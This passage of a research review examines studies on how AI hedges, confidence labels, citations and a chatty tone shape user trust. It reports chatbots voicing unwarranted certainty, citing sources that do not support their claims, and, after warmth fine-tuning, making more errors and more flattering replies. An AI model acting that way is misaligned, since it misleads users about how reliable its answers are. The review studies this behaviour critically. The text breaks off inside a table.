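Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds of the game and told them after each one whether the agent had been right. When the agent's wording matched its accuracy, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers worded confidently during the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the rounds where the wording was accurate. For a third group, the misleading answers were instead correct but worded doubtfully. This group did worse than the second at first (66% against 76%) but recovered to 98%,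 so false confidence did more lasting damage in this game. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in complete answers that people could check. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and everyone else saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half the answers were wrong.

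Some participants saw no hedges, while others saw them on a random half of the answers, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
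| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by six points and raised participants' accuracy by nine. They also made people less willing to use the system, although people did not judge it significantly less trustworthy.

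Accuracy improved here but not in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, probably because participants here checked some of the answers. In the group with first-person hedges, participants said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is mixed. Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges in agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell more with impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person hedges (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference was that "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system,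 while "It's not clear" did not.

### Do hedges make people reject correct answers?

Hedges make people reject some correct answers. When the search engine was right, an impersonal hedge reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and a first-person hedge reduced it from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the search engine was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, and a first-person hedge raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the figures are rough.

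The gains outweighed the losses because the search engine was wrong half the time. If first-person hedges had the same effects on users of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lead users to reject about 27 more right answers and about 8 more wrong ones out of every 1,000. Hedging would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

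The objection is therefore a good one against a chatbot that hedges indiscriminately. But if the same chatbot hedged half of its wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones, users would reject about three more right answers and avoid about four more wrong ones. The hedges would then help slightly, even if both mistakes were equally harmful.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors.

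### Do current models hedge in the right places?

The user experiments above used models from 2024 or earlier. People probably still read "I'm not sure" much the same way, but models may now use it differently. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models can hedge somewhat usefully when told to, but that their default wording is still a poor guide to accuracy.

In 2024, models hardly hedged at all. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked GPT-4, Gemini and other models short factual questions. They estimated a model's confidence by asking each question 20 more times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original. Unless the instructions mentioned uncertainty, the models did not hedge, even when their answers varied. The researchers also scored how well the wording matched this confidence.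 Always sounding certain would score 0.5, and a perfect match would score 1. The best score with instructions to hedge was 0.70.

Training from human feedback is a likely reason chatbots leave out expressions of doubt. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model and found that it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid expressing doubt.

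In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared newer models' hedges with whether their answers were right. They converted each hedge into a percentage using a small model trained on how people interpret hedges. The table shows the AUC on three sets of factual questions, with an ordinary prompt and with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain.

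| Model | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

The instruction helped in all nine cases. Without it, most scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, so even a reader who interpreted every phrase in the usual way would have had trouble spotting the wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's high score on SimpleQA may be partly due to refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. Its calibration on those questions was still poor, with an ECE of 0.48 without the instruction and 0.34 with it.

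A model might also use each hedge consistently, but for a different level of confidence than a person would. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by repeated sampling. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere.

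For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set, but by 0.26 for questions from a different set. A user who learned what "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could therefore be misled on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was easy to predict because it varied little from one hedge to another, so the hedges were not very informative.

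Much of the useful information came from whether a model hedged at all. The order of Qwen3-32B's phrases by confidence stayed nearly the same from one set of questions to another (correlation 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges. So users may do better to treat any hedge as a reason to check the answer than to rely much on the difference between "likely" and "possibly".

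Internal probabilities are also only a partial solution. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were better calibrated than the models' words. But when the models wrote free answers, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges. They explain that this average mostly reflects how fluent the text is. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did, may work better, but it takes an extra step.

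More training could also help. Tao and colleagues used it to improve the hedging of a small Qwen model, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes another method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that has had some success.

Even well-chosen hedges may not suit every reader. Terranova and colleagues had speakers of seven languages judge how confident an AI seemed from phrases in their own language. Japanese speakers read less confidence into the strongest phrases than the others did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read more into the weakest. Each language had only seven to ten judges, and the phrases were not exact translations, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But a company that calibrates its chatbot's wording on English speakers can't assume that a translation will work equally well.

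## Citations and confidence labels

An interface can also show a confidence rating or links to sources alongside an answer. A rating is useful if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a link is useful if it leads to a page that backs up the claim. Users can't tell at a glance whether either condition is met.

### Labels on a single answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested five such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high.

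| Indicator | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Confidence label | A high- or low-confidence label, with the words "Learn more" |
| Confidence bubble | The same rating in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source icons | Icons for sources beneath the answer |
| Source icons and wording | The icons, plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources said the same |
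| None | The answer alone |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Before they learned this, the type of indicator made little difference to trust. Trust was highest with the confidence label, followed by the source icons and then the percentage, but the label and icons beat the percentage by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues report no significant difference in initial trust between any indicator and the answer alone.

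These averages combine people who saw high-confidence labels with people who saw low-confidence labels, so they hide some of the labels' effect. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and a wrong answer labeled high-confidence probably seemed about as accurate as a right one labeled low-confidence.

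Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness shifted trust by nearly two standard deviations. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge systems on their accuracy. That may be true when people find out about errors, but in ordinary use nobody tells them. A reasonable person would also ignore a confidence rating after learning whether the answer was right, so the trust ratings participants gave before they knew are a better guide to real use.

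Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high-confidence labels and 0.41 points among those who had seen low-confidence labels. The falls were especially large when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. The high-confidence group may have lost more trust partly because the labels had raised it to begin with, so it had further to fall.

Participants trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the higher stakes, which is plausible, but the wording also differed. The medical answers included advice to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening answers ended with "That's it! Easy care for a stylish plant." The researchers also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well on medical questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect of high or low confidence on perceived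 accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

### What "85%" means to users

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

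A user who reads an 85% confidence label as the chance that an answer is right should expect about 15 errors in 100 such answers and may check the important ones. If the user instead takes the label as proof that the answer has been checked, they have no reason to look further.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, yet percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Perhaps 85% is less reassuring than "high confidence", and 30% more alarming than "low confidence".

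Colour-coding can also reduce trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how much 4,927 Americans trusted answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Highlighting text in green for high confidence and orange for low made people trust the answers less. Li and Aral say this happened whether confidence was high or low, but their two highlighted versions used either orange alone or a mixture of green and orange. They didn't test green alone.

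### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' website added zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in brackets. Moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address. Some participants saw addresses from search results relevant to the answer, while others saw irrelevant addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

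Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The website searched for the relevant pages after ChatGPT had answered, so even these were not the source of its answer.

According to Ding and colleagues, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but 0.27 points of that gain disappeared when the citation was random. The loss probably doesn't show that people noticed irrelevant sources, because random and relevant citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and people did that for fewer than 10% of the cited answers. Ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to explain the whole loss, but answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. People who had checked a random citation also did not detectably lose trust in later answers.

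A likelier explanation is that the people who happened to get random citations gave lower ratings in general. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such chance differences look significant. The same flaw weakens the main finding that citations raise trust, but Li and Aral's much larger experiment supports that finding. In their experiment, reference links made people trust an answer more and be more willing to share it, and invalid or invented links had as much effect as valid ones.

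Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, which implies that people are more likely to check answers they doubt. The result fits that idea, but it doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Checking meant only revealing a citation's web address, so the results don't show what happens when people open a source and read it.

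Citations may affect trust less when the answers are political. In another experiment, 66 liberal and conservative Americans saw screenshots of ChatGPT answering questions on six divisive topics, including abortion and gun laws. The answers took a liberal, moderate or conservative position, with or without citations. Citations had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's performance or its morality. On a seven-point scale, answers that confirmed participants' presumed views scored about half a point higher for performance and about one point higher for morality than answers that challenged those views. Moderate answers scored almost as high as confirming ones.

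Someone who rejects an answer may reject its sources too. But with only six ratings from each of 66 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ding and colleagues found, which was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Many of the questions also depended on values, so the results can't show whether citations make people more credulous.

### Can sources help people catch errors?

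Good sources can help people reject false answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
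|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as longer explanations made answers more convincing in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

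Most people did little reading to get this benefit, if they got it at all, since 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even participants who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% for those who had no sources. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

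These citations were close to a best case, since the links were real and relevant and the pages tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might make people more credulous by making a wrong answer look better supported.

Some explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The size of this effect is uncertain because only three explanations contained contradictions, and they were for different questions than the consistent ones.

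### What people check outside the laboratory

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

Users do some of this checking in real conversations. Biswas and Lin separated users who asked for support ("What is your source?") from those who disputed the answer or offered a correction. Both kinds were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the user questioned more than 70% of the answers. Requests for technical help were nearly three times as likely as writing tasks to lead to such a conversation.

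Users questioned answers more often when they contained web addresses. This doesn't show that links make people suspicious, because chatbots may provide more links when a subject is disputed or a user has already asked for evidence. Some of the checking visible in the chat is also weak, because asking "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the system that gave the answer.

Browsing records, unlike chat logs, show whether people open links, and they suggest that few people open sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and people may treat a search summary differently from a chatbot's answer.

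In a small study with similar results, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a single task, judging the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, where the students engaged with references most, their click rate on references was only about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

### When a citation is evidence

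A citation works as evidence only if users can open it, the page supports the claim, and at least some users check it.

The sources chatbots cite now usually exist. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only 1–2% of citations were hallucinated. A much bigger problem is that real sources often don't fully support the claims they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three Chinese models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%.

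*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a similar problem in Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. Of 12,175 cited statements that an automated tool could check, the cited text supported 47.1%. The tool may have made mistakes. A statement can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it, but the link then gives the reader no reason to believe the statement.

The way models produce citations may be part of the cause. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports van Dort and Heuss's finding that adding a citation and drawing the claim from the cited passage are separate inside the model. A model can therefore place a citation beside a claim that came from somewhere else.

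A link can be evidence that an answer is right, even for users who don't open it, if the chatbot provides links for right answers more often than for wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it attaches a link to every answer, the link doesn't help these users tell right answers from wrong ones. But suppose the company checks each page and shows a link only if the page supports the claim, which is the case for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Answers with links will then be right 94% of the time, and those without will be right 50% of the time.

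A company has little reason to fix errors that users don't notice, such as bad links that nobody opens, but a few users who check and complain can change that. If only 1% of a search summary's million readers opened its links, 10,000 people would still check them. A chatbot's answer often has only one reader, so other users' checks may expose the chatbot's recurring errors but won't catch an error in that reader's answer.

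Users need an easy way to check a claim against its source. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked designs that quoted the relevant passage, which would let users compare it with the claim without leaving the conversation. The software should copy the passage directly from the page, because a model asked to supply the quotation could invent that too.

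## False health advice in a conversational style

A chatbot's pleasant manner may make people less inclined to check its claims. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested this manner together with a button for checking claims on 477 American adults, using false health advice, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People trusted the assistant more when it was chatty. The button reduced their trust only if they pressed it.

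### A scripted health assistant

The researchers told participants that the assistant, Aida, ran on ChatGPT's technology, but it was a mock-up that took everyone through the same prepared conversation. Each participant sent one prompt from a list of samples, according to Penn State's own account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

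Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the two styles most fully. The chatty Aida greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details in the chat, and displayed its answers letter by letter as if typing. The plain Aida did none of this. Both versions showed the false claims for about eight seconds.

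Aida's claims were scripted, so the two versions differed only in style. This is harder to do with a live model, because training a model to sound warm can also change its accuracy. But the script made the test less realistic, because nobody could question Aida about the ginger.

The researchers also put each participant in one of four conditions, which differed in whether and how they could check the claims:

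| Condition | What participants could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Read the answer | Baseline |
| Cue only | See a sign about checking, but not act on it | Trust about the same as with no check |
| Optional check | Click a button to check, or skip it | 61 of 122 clicked; trust fell among those who did |
| Required check | Click the button before continuing | Trust fell |

The two news accounts disagree about the cue. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a "check this information" button that didn't work. Some users might find such a button reassuring, because it suggests only that the information can be checked, not that it may be wrong. If Век is right, the experiment tested only the effect of seeing a button and provides little evidence about warning icons.

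### More trust in a false claim

Participants rated their trust in Aida, how believable its answers were, and how human or machine-like it seemed. In its account of the study, Penn State reported that the chatty style raised trust, but not by how much. With about 238 people per style, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.3. A statistically significant increase in trust could therefore be fairly modest.

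People can also trust a claim more without believing it. If the average rating for the ginger claim rose from 2.0 to 2.3 out of 7, people would have found it more credible but still mostly rejected it. The result therefore doesn't mean that a few pleasantries will persuade most cancer patients to give up treatment. Liao is still right to call it worrying, because even a small shift matters when the alternative to ginger is chemotherapy and millions of people ask chatbots about their health.

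The researchers tested only false claims, so the experiment can't show whether the chatty style would also have made people more willing to accept good advice, though it probably would have. Ignoring correct advice to see a doctor can do a patient as much harm as believing a false claim about ginger, so a friendly style that misleads some patients might also help others.

### Seeming less like a machine

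Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The chatty style weakened this belief about Aida, and people who held it less strongly trusted Aida more. The style did not strengthen the opposite stereotype, that machines are accurate and objective.

If this is right, people were making a strange inference, because a cold, mechanical system with no intuition or emotional sensitivity could still correctly say whether ginger works better than chemotherapy. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the chatty style seems to have changed people's impression of the chatbot's benevolence more than their impression of its ability, although ability is what matters for a question about cancer treatment.

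The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on trust. Researchers usually test a mechanism like this by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the style changes the belief, and *b* is how much trust differs between people whose belief differs by one point, within the same style. If the chatty style makes Aida seem 0.5 points less mechanical, and each point less mechanical goes with 0.4 points more trust, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points of trust.

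Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of *a* but not of *b*. People who like Aida may rate it as both less mechanical and more trustworthy, which would make *b* positive even if neither rating affected the other. To test the mechanism properly, researchers would have to change the belief by some other means, such as telling some participants that Aida can recognise emotions, and see whether trust also changed.

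An earlier conference abstract, also by Liao and Sundar, reports the same design and number of participants but attributes the result to a different rule of thumb, the social presence heuristic, which is based on the feeling of being with someone. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that feels like company probably also feels less mechanical. But the change in explanation suggests that the data don't single out one mechanism.

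### People who choose to check

Trust fell among people who clicked the optional button, but that alone doesn't show that checking lowered it, because those who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Suppose half the participants would rate their trust in Aida at 5 out of 7 and the other half at 3, and only the less trusting half click the button. Clickers would average 3 and non-clickers 5, so the button would seem to have reduced trust by two points even if the check changed nobody's mind.

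The required check solves this problem because everyone in the required group clicks. In the same example, that group would average 4, the same as the group with no check, and the researchers would correctly conclude that checking did nothing. Any real difference between these two groups is due to the check.

The optional group is still useful if you count all of it, including those who skipped the check. The effect on the people who chose to click is then

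(average trust with no check − average trust with the optional check) / share who clicked.

If trust averaged 4.0 with no check and 3.6 with the optional one, and half the group clicked, checking lowered trust among those who clicked by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8 points. This assumes that the button has no effect on people who ignore it. If Век's description is correct, the researchers also built a button that nobody could use, perhaps to test this assumption. Trust with that button was about the same as with no check, so the assumption looks reasonable, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed with roughly 120 people per group.

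*The Decision to Verify*, the trivia experiment with the emoji-using chatbot, shows that comparing people who check with people who don't can be misleading. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, got more questions right overall (*p* < .001). But individual participants did no better on questions where they opened more of these sources than usual (*p* = .98). The researchers recommend checking one AI against another, but their result may mean only that people who do this are better at finding answers. Participants may also have checked more when a question was hard, which would hide a real benefit.

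### Why optional checks reach the wrong people

Half of the optional group clicked, a high rate compared with ordinary use. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* and found that 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only about a fifth of those 63 had cross-checked the information, and about half had followed the advice. With so few people, the true share who cross-check could be from a tenth to a third. People were less likely to cross-check or follow advice from chatbots than from search engines and health websites, so these users weren't simply believing whatever the chatbot told them. Some may not have checked because they didn't intend to act on the answer.

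The bigger weakness of an optional button is that the people most at risk are probably the least likely to press it. In *The Decision to Verify*, 82 of the 199 participants opened an ordinary web page for all six questions, while 63 never opened one. Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants opened one. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of doing so for a given question. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the quiz, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had found errors while searching. Even so, people who trust a chatbot completely are unlikely to be eager to check it.

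Requiring a check avoids this problem but creates others. If a chatbot's health answers are right 95% of the time, users will find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20 required checks, and many will learn to click through without reading, as they do with cookie notices. A company could instead require checks only for claims that could do serious harm, such as those about drug doses or replacing a prescribed treatment.

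Aida's check could expose the errors because the researchers had planted them. If a company's software can detect that the ginger claim is false, the company should run it before showing the answer, so that users don't need a button. A button makes more sense when the software can find relevant evidence but a person has to judge it, for example when studies conflict. Liao and Sundar didn't test that case, or what happens when a check confirms a claim, whether correctly or not. Sundar calls the check a "useful antidote" to the chatbot's conversational persuasiveness. It does seem to help against planted errors, but a faulty check could give users another reason to believe a wrong answer.

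### Which parts of a conversation matter?

The chatty Aida combined small talk, memory and simulated typing, so the experiment can't show which of them raised trust. Memory can be a legitimate reason for trust, because an assistant that remembers a user's kidney disease can give safer advice about painkillers. Aida's memory was scripted, however. Small talk and simulated typing aren't evidence of good advice, and a company could remove the simulated typing at almost no cost.

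The researchers could have separated the effects of small talk, memory and typing without many more participants by switching each feature on or off at random, giving eight versions of Aida. About half of the 477 participants would then have had each feature. Each comparison would have been as precise as the one between the chatty and plain versions, as long as no feature strongly changed the effect of another.

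In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 people in the United States answers from a simulated language model. The answers came either as text alone or as text with a spoken voice, and the model called itself either "I" or "the system". With the voice, people saw the model as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. On this evidence, adding a voice matters more than using "I". The effect of "I" may also depend on what follows it, since people in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment agreed with the AI less when some of its answers began "I'm not sure".

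In *The Decision to Verify*, the warm style had no significant effect on whether people sent the chatbot more messages, opened other AI tools or visited ordinary web pages. This is only weak evidence that warmth doesn't affect checking, because the estimates were very imprecise. For ordinary web pages, the data are compatible with anything from a tenth to three times the odds of checking.

The effect on agreement is also less clear than the paper suggests. Yazan and colleagues predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot in general, and the test of that prediction fell short of significance (*p* = .077). They emphasise the increase for wrong answers, but the increase for right answers was similar, so the data give no evidence that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones.

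However, the analysis may understate the effect of warmth. It adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured only after participants had used the warm or neutral chatbot. If warmth raised trust and trust raised agreement, this adjustment would remove part of warmth's effect on agreement. The difference between the two styles was also fairly mild. On average, participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 and the neutral one's at 4.78, which was already above the middle of the scale.

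Few participants seem to have been aware of any influence from the chatbot's warmth. Only seven mentioned it when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against it, including one who described the chatbot as "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works subconsciously. They may be right, but participants would also not have mentioned warmth if it had made no difference to them, and about half had used the neutral chatbot.

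### Does the effect last?

Participants encountered Aida only once, and briefly. People who use a chatbot for months may get used to its conversational style, or notice enough errors to trust it less.

Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, with 618 people in the first survey and 485 in the last. In each survey, people who saw AI as more of a social actor than a tool also tended to find it more credible. Enjoyment of using AI and its perceived intelligence statistically mediated this link, as did social presence in the first survey. This pattern resembles Liao and Sundar's explanation, but it comes from comparing different people at the same moment.

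To find out whether changes in one feeling lead to changes in another, Klein and Utz used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each person's score in each survey into three parts:

score = average for that survey + the person's usual distance from the average + that survey's departure from usual

The model then tests whether a person's departure from their usual level on one measure predicts a departure on another measure in the next survey. For example, it tests whether someone who enjoys using AI more than usual in March finds it more credible than usual in June.

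The distinction matters because two feelings can be correlated across people without affecting each other. Suppose Ana always rates AI 6 out of 7 for both enjoyment and credibility, while Ben always rates it 3 for both. A single survey of the two would show a perfect correlation. But their ratings never change, so there is no evidence that making AI more enjoyable for Ben would make him find it more credible.

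Klein and Utz tested whether seeing AI as a social actor leads people to enjoy it more or perceive it as more intelligent, and whether this in turn makes them find it more credible. They found no support for this when they looked at changes within people over time. The links in each survey may therefore reflect stable differences between people, such as a general enthusiasm for technology.

This result doesn't contradict Liao and Sundar's experiment. A chatty style could raise trust during a conversation, and the model would not detect the effect if it faded long before the next survey. Even a brief rise in trust could harm someone who acts on false medical advice the same day. Klein and Utz also didn't change how any chatbot behaved, so their survey shows which of users' impressions are correlated, not what a new design would do. They found no sign that using mainly voice or mainly text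 affected credibility through these feelings, whereas the voice in Cohn and colleagues' experiment raised ratings of accuracy. But the people in the survey chose for themselves whether to talk or type, so the same caution applies to the finding about voice.

Users' accounts of one chatbot suggest that averages may hide opposite reactions. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 young Swedes and Norwegians to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. Some found it more natural to talk to over time, while others grew more critical as they noticed errors, adverts or a lack of openness about their data. Most liked its quick, friendly style, but some found it too friendly and trusted it less as a result, including one who called it "a system to stroke one's ego rather than something constructive".

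People who used My AI like a search engine were often disappointed by its answers, while those who treated it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecision. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and were too few to show how common either reaction is. But if the pattern holds more widely, a chatty style could make health errors more dangerous by encouraging people to see the chatbot as company and so expect less accuracy from it, an effect that Aida's single conversation couldn't show.

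## Training models to sound warm

Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that all five made more mistakes. This made the models less trustworthy, regardless of how much users trusted them.

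### How the researchers made the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took their training examples from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, with a balance of factual questions, creative requests, technical help, advice and refusals. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies as if they came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". According to an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact while adding empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we". They checked 50 rewritten messages against the originals.

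The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B on the new replies. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on extra examples so it becomes more likely to write text like them. They tested each model after two passes through the examples, because further passes added little warmth.

They measured warmth with an automatic score, which uses a small, older language model to compare how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said":

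warmth = log P(text | close relationship) − log P(text | distant relationship)

The score is crude. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared it with people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic. The score matched those judgements only 31% of the time, while GPT-4o matched them 78% of the time. But warmth is slightly different from empathy, and Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' replies. The raters found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

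The researchers then gave the original and warm models four sets of questions with known answers:

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
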